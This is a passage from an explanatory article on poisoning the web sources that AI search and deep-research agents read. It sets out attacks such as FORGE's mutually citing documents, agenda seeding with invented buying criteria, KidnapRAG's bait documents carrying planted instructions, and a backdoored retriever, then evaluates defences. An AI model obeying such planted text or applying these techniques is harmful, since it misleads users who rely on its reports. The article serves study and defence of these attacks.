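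A team at Fudan University tried something close to this on the live web in April 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. From ordinary accounts, the researchers posted articles about an invented concept, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Eight of ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search, cited the posts about the invented concept within a week. From the day each tool first cited one of these posts, ChatGPT linked to them in 7 of 20 answers and Grok in 30 of 32. Fewer answers repeated the invented details (10% for ChatGPT, 53% for Grok and none for Perplexity).

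The posts on the other two subjects mostly failed. None of these four tools cited the keyboard posts, and only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 11% of its answers. Competition may explain this, since the keyboard was up against real products and the programmers question already had an existing debate. But the subjects differed in other ways too, so the test can't isolate the cause. It also covered search tools that give short answers, and a deep research agent might behave differently. Still, the result fits the experiments on stored collections, where planted text did best when few documents contained the correct answer. For the analyst, the subject most at risk is probably the small robot maker her company wants to buy.

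Some people say they have manipulated AI answers about products and reputations. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. In Daily Maverick's *We worried AI would make things up* (2026), the marketer Felix Norton says he jokingly declared himself South Africa's leading GEO expert on LinkedIn, and that three days later Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim and cited his post. These are single demonstrations, and neither article reports how many similar attempts failed.

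The evidence of commercial manipulation comes mostly from people who see the planted text, rather than from tests of its effect. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a large forum about supplements and longevity, banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy because, they said, companies selling these products were flooding the forum to get into AI answers. The moderators didn't measure whether any chatbot repeated the spam.

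Criminals may be doing the same with telephone numbers. Vigilance Security describes a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which attackers publish fake support pages, documents and reviews so that chatbots will give out fraudulent contact details. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the company counted at least 374 businesses whose names the attackers used, including airlines and banks. Nobody has independently checked that number, and it doesn't measure how many people lost money. Dong and colleagues do cite one person who lost money, a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

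## How does one planted idea spread through a whole report?

WARP, the attack on forum and wiki pages, was designed to get one product's name into a report. But because what a research agent reads affects what it searches for next, a planted page can also influence parts of the report that don't cite it.

Say the analyst's agent begins with a broad search on warehouse robots and reads a page where an attacker claims that companies have stopped buying robots and now lease them. The agent adds the sub-question "Why are companies switching to leasing?" to its plan. The attacker has published other pages on leasing. They match the new sub-question much better than they matched the analyst's request, so the agent now finds them too. It takes notes on them and bases its next questions on those notes.

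Dong and colleagues found that extra searches protect an agent. Because of this feedback loop, though, extra searches may bring in more planted pages if the attacker has influenced the queries.

### How FORGE takes over a sub-question

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, designed an attack around this loop. The attacker starts with a narrative V, such as "buying warehouse robots is a losing investment", and breaks it into a chain of claims:

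c₁ → c₂ → … → c_j = V

The attacker then writes j documents, one per claim. Each document opens with an undisputed fact, such as that robot batteries wear out, and moves through several plausible steps until its claim looks like a conclusion. Each also cites the conclusions of the earlier documents as established findings. The last document presents the narrative as the point where several lines of research meet. An agent that checks whether its sources agree will find that they do, even though the same attacker planned them all.

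The agent does a first search before it plans. If planted documents rank high in that search, the planner may write a sub-question that fits the narrative. For each sub-question t, the test system scored every document d like this:

score(d, t) = α × BM25(d, t) + (1 − α) × cos(d, t)

BM25 is a standard measure of how well the words match, cos is the similarity of the two embeddings, and α was 0.4. The attacker can't change the formula, but a hijacked sub-question changes t, which tends to raise the scores of the planted documents on that subject. The model summarises what it finds for the sub-question, and the summary goes into the report, so one hijacked sub-question can be enough even if all the others are clean.

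In one run, the user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted narrative was that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and "sonofusion" had replaced it. The agent gave sonofusion its own sub-question. Over the whole run, 77% of the sub-questions followed the narrative and 86% of the retrieved documents contained planted material.

### Measuring how much of a report is affected

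An attack success rate that only records whether a planted claim appears is too crude for ten pages of text. One stray sentence and a report built around a false story would count the same. Pan and colleagues therefore score severity with a measure they call PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and 10 from each planted document. It sorts the report's claims into five types, and marks a claim as infected if its meaning matches a planted one. Each type has a weight w:

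PRISM = Σ infected(c) × w(c) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over the report's claims c, and infected(c) is 1 if c is infected and 0 otherwise. The table shows the calculation for an invented report on warehouse robots.

| Type of claim | Example | Weight | Claims | Total weight | Infected claims | Infected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | "The battery lasts eight hours" | 4 | 20 | 80 | 1 | 4 |
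| Prescriptive | "The company should lease" | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluative | "Alder's robots are better built" | 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | "Repair costs drove buyers away" | 7 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 14 |
| Framing | "The age of ownership is ending" | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | | | 30 | 147 | 5 | 34 |

PRISM's severity score is 34/147, or 23%, while a simple count of infected claims gives 5/30, or 17%. PRISM's score is higher because four of the five infected claims explain causes or frame the whole subject.

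The researchers chose the weights themselves and haven't tested whether a framing claim misleads readers twice as much as a factual one. When they tried other weightings, the scores changed but still rose as the attacker added documents. The labels seem fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with the model on whether a claim was infected in 284 of 300 cases, and seven different judge models gave average severities between 23.8% and 28.2% for the same ten runs.

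### What five planted documents did

The main test used 25 questions and gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, running on GPT-4.1 and smaller OpenAI models. For each sub-question, the researchers added planted documents to the genuine web results and ranked them all with the formula above. They kept only as many documents as the search had originally returned, so each planted document they kept replaced a genuine one.

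With five planted documents, average severity was 26.4%, so about a quarter of the weighted content of the reports followed the attacker's narrative. The subject made a large difference:

| Type of question | Severity |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a trend | 35.1% |
| Surveying facts | 33.5% |
| Tracing a history | 30.9% |
| Discussing a controversy | 18.2% |
| Comparing methods | 14.2% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that forecasts are affected most because few firm facts constrain claims about what will cause what. A comparison requires the model to set the options side by side, which leaves less room for a story. In the analyst's report, the robot market forecast may therefore be easier to corrupt than the vendor comparison. The ranking is only a rough guide, though, because there were only five questions of each type.

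The attacker in this test was also stronger than "five documents" suggests, because the agent retrieved so few pages per sub-question that 52% of all the pages it retrieved were planted. On ten of the questions, severity was 38.5% for gpt-researcher, 15.9% for DeerFlow and 7.5% for Perplexica, the latter two being other open systems. Perplexica filters its results more aggressively, and on some questions few or no planted documents got through. The researchers call their web results an upper bound because the simulation ignored site reputation and spam filters.

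Severity was higher when the documents supported each other. On the same ten questions, it fell from 38.5% to 27.9% when each document still argued for its claim but didn't support the others, and to 20.6% when the documents did neither. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) also studies mutual support. It keeps the number of planted pages the same at three levels of sophistication, so any difference comes from how the pages present their claims. Luo and colleagues report its finding that agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages backed each other up.

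The best evidence for the feedback loop comes from a test that varied the plan separately from the documents available to the searches. The researchers saved the lists of sub-questions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reused each list with either one or five planted documents available. The table gives the severity.

| Sub-questions saved from | One document available | Five documents available |
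|---|---|---|
| Runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four more planted documents made no difference, presumably because few of the queries were about their subject. Switching to the second list raised severity by 8.7 points without adding any documents. The attack mainly affected what the agent looked up, so Pan and colleagues' own defence, root-query anchoring, ties follow-up questions to the user's original request.

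### From slogans to statistics

Users of gpt-researcher can set how deep the research goes. At each extra level, the agent turns its findings into new questions and searches again. When the researchers varied the depth with three planted documents, severity stayed between 13% and 16%, although they had expected the damage to build up. The narrative showed up mostly as framing in shallow runs, but moved into factual claims from the second level on.

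Two reports on industrial policy, both from the same planted narrative, show the shift. The report from depth 2 called market neutrality a myth and a strategic weakness for countries that believe in it. The report from depth 4 stated that government steering multiplies the impact of capital by up to five and that a certain kind of industrial cluster raises patents per worker by 250%. A reader will probably recognise the first as opinion, but the second looks like research.

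In the main test, three planted documents gave an average severity of 23.6%, well above the 13–16% in the depth test, so the scores depend heavily on settings or chance. However, the shift from framing to facts appeared under every weighting the researchers tried.

### An invented reason to buy

FORGE plants false conclusions. Luo and colleagues tested a different attack, agenda seeding, which plants a new way of comparing products and lets the agent reach the conclusion itself. None of the attack's pages contains an instruction or says the attacker's product is the best overall.

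The experiment used a small offline web covering 20 kinds of consumer products, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. Each kind had five invented products with fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the criteria and was clearly the best, but the attacker promoted the third-best.

The attacker publishes three pages on three sites. The first is a buying guide that recommends the same products as other guides but adds that reviewers often overlook a certain measurement, which the attacker invented. The guide never mentions the attacker's product. The other two pages are a laboratory report and a technical explainer, and in both the attacker's product leads on that measurement by a wide margin.

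In one run about portable power stations, the agent's first searches returned the guide and the explainer, which described an invented "Transient Load Stability Index". The agent then searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. Its final report ranked the attacker's product first, although that product was not the best on any of the four ordinary criteria.

For comparison, the researchers tested two other attacks that also used three pages each. One used GEO, with pages that called the product the best overall and supported this with statistics and expert quotations. The other used the same pages plus a sentence telling AI assistants to put the product first. The researchers ran each attack with three models (Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3), both with 18 honest pages per kind of product and with only 6. Each figure in the table comes from 100 runs.

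| Attack | Attacker's product first, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product first, 6 honest pages | Best product first, 18 honest pages | Best product first, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| GEO plus instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agents read the GEO pages in every run and cited them in nearly every report, but the pages rarely had their intended effect. The added instruction didn't clearly help, and its results are too close to zero to rule out chance. Agenda seeding worked far better than either.

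### Why honest sources don't correct it

A page that falsely calls Birch's robot the best overall contradicts the pages that rate Alder's higher. The agent can compare them, and if most pages rate Alder's higher, it will usually go with the majority.

An attacker could publish a page claiming that buyers should focus on "restart drift", an invented measure of how far a robot strays after a power cut. Honest reviewers don't dispute this because they have never heard of restart drift. When the agent searches for the term, it finds only the attacker's pages, which all rank Birch first. Birch still loses on the other criteria, but the agent now has to decide how much weight to give restart drift, and it can't do that by counting sources.

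The attacker has in effect created a data void and filled it. Real research sometimes turns up a problem that most reviewers missed, so ignoring every unfamiliar criterion would be a poor solution. If the analyst's agent found one page about a fire risk in a certain type of battery, she would want it to follow up.

The models differed mainly in how much weight they gave the invented criterion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but put the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs with 18 honest pages and 7.5% with 6. The corresponding rates were 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash, and 30% in both conditions for Kimi-K3. All three resisted plain advertising about equally well. Luo and colleagues conclude that spotting promotion and judging whether a criterion deserves attention are separate abilities. Even when a model resists the attack, its report mentions restart drift,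 and the analyst may give that criterion more weight than the model did.

The feedback loop helps this attack but isn't essential to it. The agents searched for the invented criterion by name in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% with 6. When the researchers allowed Qwen and DeepSeek only one round of searching, the share of runs in which the attacker's product came first fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, a drop of about five runs out of 80. With only 6 honest pages, the agents usually found the laboratory report or the explainer in the first round, before they had any reason to look for either.

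The experiment shows that the attack can work but, as Luo and colleagues say, not how often it would succeed against a real product. The brands were invented, so the models had no information from training to counter the planted pages. A single language model wrote all 360 honest pages, and the agents found them by simple keyword search. With three planted pages and six honest ones, a third of everything written about the product was planted. The reports were only 300 to 500 words long, and in a ten-page report the invented criterion could get its own section or go unnoticed among twenty others.

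### Leading the agent away in stages

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more forceful version of trajectory hijacking, which uses three kinds of documents in sequence to take the agent off its question altogether. The attacker first asks the system the question and notes its search queries, which several commercial services display. For each query, the attacker writes a "bait" document, claiming that a term in the question is wrong or means something else and recommending a search for an invented phrase.

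Only the attacker's documents contain that phrase, so no legitimate documents compete with them in the next search. That search returns a "chain-link" document, which gives the agent a reason to continue and recommends another phrase to search for. After one or more of these, the agent reaches a final document that tells it to give the attacker's answer. In one run, an agent that was asked whether two plants were both orchids ended up searching for a famous quotation by a person who doesn't exist.

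The researchers tested four open models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of questions that need several facts to answer. The attack produced the attacker's answer in 23–78% of cases, depending on the model and question set. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same agents, never exceeded 10%. The agents often noticed that a single planted text conflicted with the question and went back to their original search.

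The attack worked much better when it was split across several documents. When the researchers merged them into one, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% with the model Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% with QwQ-32B. Adding chain-link documents helped the attacker only up to a point. QwQ-32B gave the attacker's answer 19% of the time with no chain-link documents, 51% with three and 31% with four.

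The most relevant result for long reports comes from runs without the final document. The agent never gave the attacker's answer in these runs, but Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68% to 24%. An attacker who only wants to keep an agent from finding the right answer may therefore not need to supply a false one.

KidnapRAG depends more on the model following instructions than agenda seeding does. Its last document contains an open instruction, and in the orchid run the agent treated the bait as an instruction too. Models that have learned to ignore commands in their sources may resist it better than these did. The attacker also needs to predict the agent's queries. When the researchers hid the queries from the attacker, the attack still succeeded 23–38% of the time with the two models tested this way. All these tests used short questions with short answers, so nobody has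 yet measured what the attack does to a full report.

### Repeating the evidence in every round

Later reading can dilute a planted page, but an attacker can prevent this by planting something in every round. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called Breadcrumbing, in which the attacker adds one entry to each search's results and coordinates the entries so that they support each other over the whole run. According to their summary, this raises the success rate significantly. The attacker must be able to insert search results.

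*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies an attacker who controls the retriever, the component that runs the agent's searches. The researchers trained a retriever to promote one chosen document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, whenever a hidden trigger was active. The agents rewrote their queries from round to round, but on at least 99.8% of questions every search returned the article. A standard score for answer quality fell by 22 to 30 points. The agents also searched for about one more round on average, but this didn't repair the answers. A company that supplies the retriever could carry out this attack, but an outsider who can only publish a web page could not.

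### True statements that mislead

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted only accurate documents. They changed a question slightly so that it had a different answer, then added documents that correctly answered the changed version. In their example, the original question asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, and the document accurately reports which film the presenters first announced by mistake. An agent that reads the document carelessly will give the wrong winner.

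The tests covered three models on four sets of questions, or 12 combinations. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for research, had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0%. In every combination, the agents sometimes gave the answer to the neighbouring question. In one combination, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one of those runs it used the neighbouring fact as a clue to the right answer.

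Part of the difference between models came from which search results they opened. On one question set, snippets from the added documents appeared in the search results of every run the researchers examined. Tongyi opened at least one of these documents in 74 of 100 runs, and Gemini in 2.

A true fact can also send the research in a new direction. In one run, the agent needed the catalogue number of a chemical compound and found its molecular weight instead. It identified this as the wrong kind of number, but searched for a compound with that weight and returned the catalogue number of a different substance. The final answer was neither the correct one nor the one in the planted document, so a check for the planted answer would have missed the error.

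The document's position in the search may matter too. Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer in 9% of runs when the document appeared early and 15% when it appeared late, though with 100 runs each the difference could be chance. In FORGE, early documents did the most damage, but the two experiments measured different things, so the results may not conflict. Early reading affects which questions the agent asks, and the last thing it reads may have more influence on the answer it writes.

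The researchers added the documents to simulated search results and never published them, so the test covers only what agents do with such pages once they find them. A robot maker could use the same weakness with a page that is entirely accurate, so fact-checking would not catch it. The page could closely match searches for robots that work in cold stores while stating, somewhere in the specifications, that the robot stops working below 5°C.

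### Making the research cost more

Some attackers may only want to use up the agent's budget, whatever the report concludes. Luo and colleagues summarise two ways to do this. OverThink hides decoy problems in web pages so that a reasoning model does extra reasoning to solve them. The method in *Breaking Agents* pushes an agent into repeating the same actions.

A third study, *Agent-Fence*, compared 14 classes of attack on eight types of agent and rated this kind, which it calls wallet draining, as the highest risk. *Agent-Fence* is also the only one of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' review that deals with cost. The extra round of searching in *Backdoor in the Loop* gives some idea of the scale, but that was a side effect of an attack with another aim.

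Such attacks are hard to spot because a research agent is supposed to dig deeper. A page that raises five new questions about robot safety standards could be a trap or a good source. Developers can limit the bill by capping the number of searches. But under a cap, searching for answers to the attacker's questions leaves fewer searches for the analyst's, and her report may end up with a thin section on prices.

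## Can a system reach sound conclusions from partly poisoned sources?

An agent that reads the open web will sometimes read planted pages. Defences can try to keep these pages out or limit how much they change the conclusions, but each defence works only under a particular condition.

| Defence | Works only if |
|---|---|
| Blocking sites that anyone can edit | The planted text is on such a site |
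| Flagging text that reads oddly | Planted text is worded differently from honest text |
| Answering from each passage separately | Honest passages outnumber planted ones |
| Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge | The model already knows the subject |
| Telling the agent to check its sources | The agent can work out which sources to doubt |
| Tying searches to the original question | The attack leads away from that question |
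| Marking ideas that came from a single site | The attacker uses only one site |

Luo and colleagues drew up a longer list of this kind and gave a known weakness for every entry.

### Blocking sites that anyone can edit

WARP plants text on forum and wiki pages, so the simplest defense is to stop reading them. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without a blocklist of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The blocklist keeps comments planted on those platforms from reaching the agent.

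The reports seemed only slightly worse. A language model rated them for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't run extra searches to make up the difference.

However, Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score would register a real loss, because it mostly reflects how well the model writes. The source diversity they measured fell from 0.604 to 0.585, but this measure doesn't fully capture the difference between a first-person account and a company's web page. They say in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but this test gives little evidence either way. If blocking removes a warehouse manager's forum post, which may be the only honest account of a robot that jams in dusty aisles, the analyst's report could leave out the problem and still read just as well.

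A blocklist also misses unlisted public sites and pages on an attacker's own site, which FORGE and agenda seeding can use. Another option is to give more weight to reputable sources. Luo and colleagues describe AuthRank, a 2025 method that scores sources by their links, much as early search engines did. The method depends on reputable sources being hard to tamper with, but a comment on a well-known forum benefits from the forum's reputation. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders can easily modify 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

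### Looking for text that reads oddly

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some attacks on stored collections use computed strings of tokens that look like gibberish and have very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can catch them.

WARP's planted text is ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors on 300 forum snippets with planted text and 300 clean ones of the same length. The detectors' AUROC, the chance of correctly picking out the planted snippet from a random pair of one planted and one clean, was between 0.615 and 0.675. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

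The planted snippets were also less surprising than the clean ones, because a language model wrote them and people write messier forum posts. A standard filter, which removes surprising text, would therefore discard genuine posts and keep the advertising. A reversed filter wouldn't help much, since it would still misjudge about a third of the pairs and would penalise people who write well.

A language model could screen each snippet instead. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if it screened only user-generated content and 33–61% if it screened everything, but they did not determine how many planted snippets the model would catch. The screening model that Dong and colleagues tried missed more than half of the bad pages. A small classifier would need less computation, but nobody has a labelled dataset to train it on, and it would discard some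 honest posts that happen to recommend a product.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack by comparing each poisoned report with the clean report on the same question, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The averages for the three systems were 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. The researchers conclude that this kind of output filter doesn't work.

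The baseline may make the attack look stealthier than it is, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer test. Even so, adding one product name changes little in a long text, and an operator normally has no clean report for comparison.

### Answering from each passage separately

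An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which keeps the passages separate. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only one answer.

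The system still has to combine the answers. For a multiple-choice question it could take a vote, and if the winner led by more votes than there were planted passages, the attacker couldn't have changed the result. Free text is harder, because "Alder" and "Alder's robots break down least" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know". The system drops those replies and counts the remaining answers, n.
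2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword once per answer, so repeating a word doesn't help the attacker.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(α × n, β).
4. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

The operator chooses a fraction α and a whole number β. β sets the threshold when many passages yield an answer, and α lowers it when few do, so that the system doesn't discard everything.

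Suppose the analyst's system retrieves ten passages about which warehouse robot breaks down least often, and two of them are planted. With α = 0.5 and β = 3, the threshold is three as long as at least six passages yield an answer, and all eight honest passages do. The table uses invented counts, and Dorn is another invented robot maker.

| Keyword | Honest answers containing it | Highest count the attacker can reach | Result |
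|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | 7 | Always kept |
| Dust | 2 | 4 | Attacker decides |
| Birch | 1 | 3 | Attacker decides |
| Dorn | 0 | 2 | Never kept |

An attacker who promotes Dorn fails, because two planted answers can't reach a threshold of three. Promoting Birch works better because one honest passage already mentions Birch, perhaps only to say that its robots are cheap, and the planted answers raise the count to three. The model then receives the names Alder and Birch without the counts, which would show that Alder had more support.

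The same reasoning gives RobustRAG its certificate, a proof of the worst an attacker could do with a given number of passages, k′. A keyword always survives if its honest count is at least μ and never survives if that count is below μ − k′. The attacker decides whether keywords in between survive. In the example, the attacker controls two keywords, so only four sets of keywords can reach the model, and an evaluator runs the model on each. If the answer is always Alder, nothing the attacker writes in those two passages can change it, even if he knows exactly how the defence works. If any set produces Birch, the question gets no certificate. It also gets none when the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, because there are too many sets to try.

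On RealtimeQA, one of three test sets, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It had certified correct answers to 38% of the questions, while ordinary RAG had none. The evaluation mainly assumed one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and hidden-instruction attacks from over 90% to about 10%. So the defence stopped these attacks on many questions where it couldn't guarantee that a stronger attack would fail. The models tested, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are all now old.

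To compute a certificate, the evaluator needs to know the correct answer and which passages are not poisoned. The 38% therefore measures how the method performs on test questions, and the analyst can't use it to determine whether a particular sentence in her report is safe.

### From keywords to paragraphs

Counting keywords works well for answers of a few words, but loses too much information when the answer is a paragraph. For longer text, RobustRAG chooses one token at a time. It runs the model on each passage separately, along with the text written so far, to get a probability for every possible next token. It then adds up these probabilities across the passages. If the top token's total exceeds the second's by more than a margin η, the system uses the top token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have written without any passages.

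A planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. Let δ be the leading token's advantage when only the honest passages count. With k′ planted passages, there are three cases:

| Honest lead | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| δ > k′ + η | Nothing |
| k′ − η ≤ δ ≤ k′ + η | At most, make the system use the token written without passages |
| δ < k′ − η | Choose the token |

Suppose an attacker plants two passages and the margin is 1. If the honest passages give "Alder" a total of 6.1 and "Birch" 0.9, the lead is 5.2 and the attacker cannot change the token. If the lead were 2, the attacker could make the system ignore its sources for that token, and if it were 0.5, the attacker could choose the token.

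Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on writing biographies. They had more success certifying long text when the margin was above zero, and say that generating some tokens without the passages didn't hurt quality much, because many words follow from the rest of the sentence. That applies to a word like "company", but if the next token is part of a robot's price, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, so the text may still be wrong even though it is safe from planted passages. Writing a biography is also very different from writing a ten-page market report, because a biography covers one person and uses one set of passages.

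### Why the guarantee covers only one search

The certificate assumes that the question and the honest passages are fixed, but an attacker who steers a research agent's searches influences both. A search for "restart drift", the invented measure of robot quality, finds no honest passages. Xiang and colleagues say that their method can protect an answer only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. In the main FORGE test, the attacker's pages made up more than half of what the agent retrieved.

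The agent could avoid this by planning only from keywords that passed the count, but it would then never follow up on anything that only one or two pages mention. It would ignore restart drift, but also a single early report of battery fires, and finding such reports is a large part of what research is for.

A whole report is also much less likely to be fully certified than a single search. If each of 20 sub-questions independently had a 95% chance of a certificate, all 20 would have one only 36% of the time. Certifying every search would take a lot of computation too, because at Google's figure of 80 searches per report and ten passages per search, the model would write 800 separate answers before combining any of them.

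Newer work uses the same basic setting. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three texts from the eight that a search returns and combines their embeddings instead of counting words. In its default test, one of the eight texts is planted. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for research over several rounds as an open problem.

### Checking for clusters or conflicts

TrustRAG and Astute RAG, two methods from 2025, come with no such proof. According to Luo and colleagues, TrustRAG filters the retrieved texts by clustering them, while Astute RAG resolves conflicts between the texts and what the model learned in training.

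These methods probably fail in different cases. Clustering should work against PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts all repeat the same question. It has less similarity to detect with CorruptRAG, which plants only one document per question, or with FORGE, whose documents each argue for a different claim. Legitimate pages can also form a cluster, for example when ten trade sites copy one press release.

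Astute RAG could resist planted texts even when they are the majority, if the model learned the correct answer in training. For example, if it learned who played Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*, that is a reason to doubt a passage that names somebody else. But its training data may include nothing about a small robot maker, and its price information may be two years old. This is why Xiang and colleagues leave the model's own knowledge out of their analysis.

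### Telling the agent to check its sources

People often check a surprising claim by looking for a second source, and FORGE exploits this habit. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* tests search agents for the same habit with a benchmark called HAE-GEO. Each task has a question, an invented entity and a false claim about it. The agent searches either clean pages only or clean pages mixed with one of three levels of poisoned pages, which range from isolated fakes to pages that cite each other. Luo and colleagues report 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned ones per level, so about 1% of the pages at each level are poisoned.

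The benchmark records whether the agent notices a problem after reading a poisoned page, checks the claim, and corrects itself. An agent might leave out a false claim because it recognised a fake, or because the claim happened not to fit the report, and the benchmark separates these cases where an attack success rate would combine them.

Luo and colleagues report that, of ten agents, those that searched repeatedly were better at resisting the false claim in the end, but no better at recognising the suspicious evidence. Prompts telling agents to be careful led to more checking, but the agents rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted. Searching again helps little if it returns another of the attacker's pages, or if the agent doesn't change its notes afterwards.

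Luo and colleagues tried this kind of prompt against agenda seeding. They told the agent to compare its sources, to distrust criteria that only a few sources or only promotional sources mention, and to draw conclusions only from claims with several independent sources. The table combines results from Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 160 runs per figure.

| | No defence | Told to check sources |
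|---|---|---|
| Attacker's product first, under attack | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Best product first, under attack | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Best product first, no attack | 100% | 86.2% |

The prompt cut the attack's success by more than half, and with Kimi-K3 the attacker's product fell from 30% to zero, though in only 20 runs. But the agents also recommended the best product less often, with or without an attack. Many stopped choosing a top product, and 12.5% of the reports without an attack and 22.5% of those under attack named none. Caution is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, but in this experiment one product was clearly the best.

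Whether the trade is worth it depends on how common attacks are. If attackers target 100 of every 10,000 product reports and these rates apply, the prompt would prevent about 11 recommendations of the attacker's product and lose about 1,370 correct ones. An operator would accept this only if a manipulated recommendation did far more damage than a missing one, which could be true for buying a company but is unlikely for buying a robot vacuum.

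### Keeping the agent on the question

Pan and colleagues designed root-query anchoring to protect the agent's plan. The system puts the user's original question back into the prompt when the agent writes sub-questions from what it has read, and again when it takes notes and proposes the next round of questions. The prompt also asks for questions from several angles, including comparisons and different periods. Planted pages can still reach the agent, but they should have less influence on what it looks up next.

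They compared it with three other defences against FORGE on ten questions, with five planted documents each.

| Defence | Severity | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Discarding text with high perplexity | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Rewording the queries | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Root-query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.617 |

Anchoring did best on both measures. In the nuclear fusion run, it cut the share of sub-questions that followed the attacker's story from 77% to 32%. It also lowered average severity from 15.9% to 6.6% in DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% in Perplexica.

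Ten questions are few, though, and the results varied a lot between questions. In DeerFlow, the standard deviation without the defence was 17 points, larger than the average. The small sample may also explain why the perplexity filter seemed to help, even though the attackers had instructed their model to avoid text that such filters would flag. The quality scores come from attacked runs, so they don't show whether anchoring would make a report better or worse when there is no attack.

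Luo and colleagues later reported that root-query anchoring did nothing to stop agenda seeding. But they tested a different defence under the same name.

| | Pan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the defence does | Puts the original question back into the prompts | Deletes follow-up queries that are too unlike the original question |
| Attack | Linked documents that argue for a false conclusion | An invented buying criterion |
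| Measure | Weighted share of infected claims | Attacker's product ranked first |
| Without defence | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| With defence | 18.3% | 20.0% |

In the later version, the system compares the embedding of each follow-up query with that of the original question and discards the query if the similarity is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of queries in clean runs would pass. Luo and colleagues say they followed Pan and colleagues. The confusion may come from an appendix to the FORGE paper, which describes the agent as rejecting a hijacked sub-question, although the main text describes only a change to the prompts.

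The filter failed because searches for the invented criterion were hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Their median similarity to the original question was 0.42, against 0.60 for follow-up queries in clean runs, but the ranges overlapped heavily. The filter removed 39.2% of the searches for the invented criterion and 9.1% of ordinary follow-up searches. The share of runs with at least one search for the criterion fell from 75.6% to 54.4%, yet the recommendations hardly changed. Agents often found the attacker's pages in the first round, before there were any follow-up queries to filter.

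The two results are therefore compatible. There is some evidence that Pan and colleagues' version works against FORGE, but nobody has tested it against agenda seeding. It would probably struggle there too, because an agent that has just reread the question "Which robot should we buy?" could sensibly search for restart drift next. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could match the documents' wording to the original question so that they are still retrieved.

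### Asking where an idea came from

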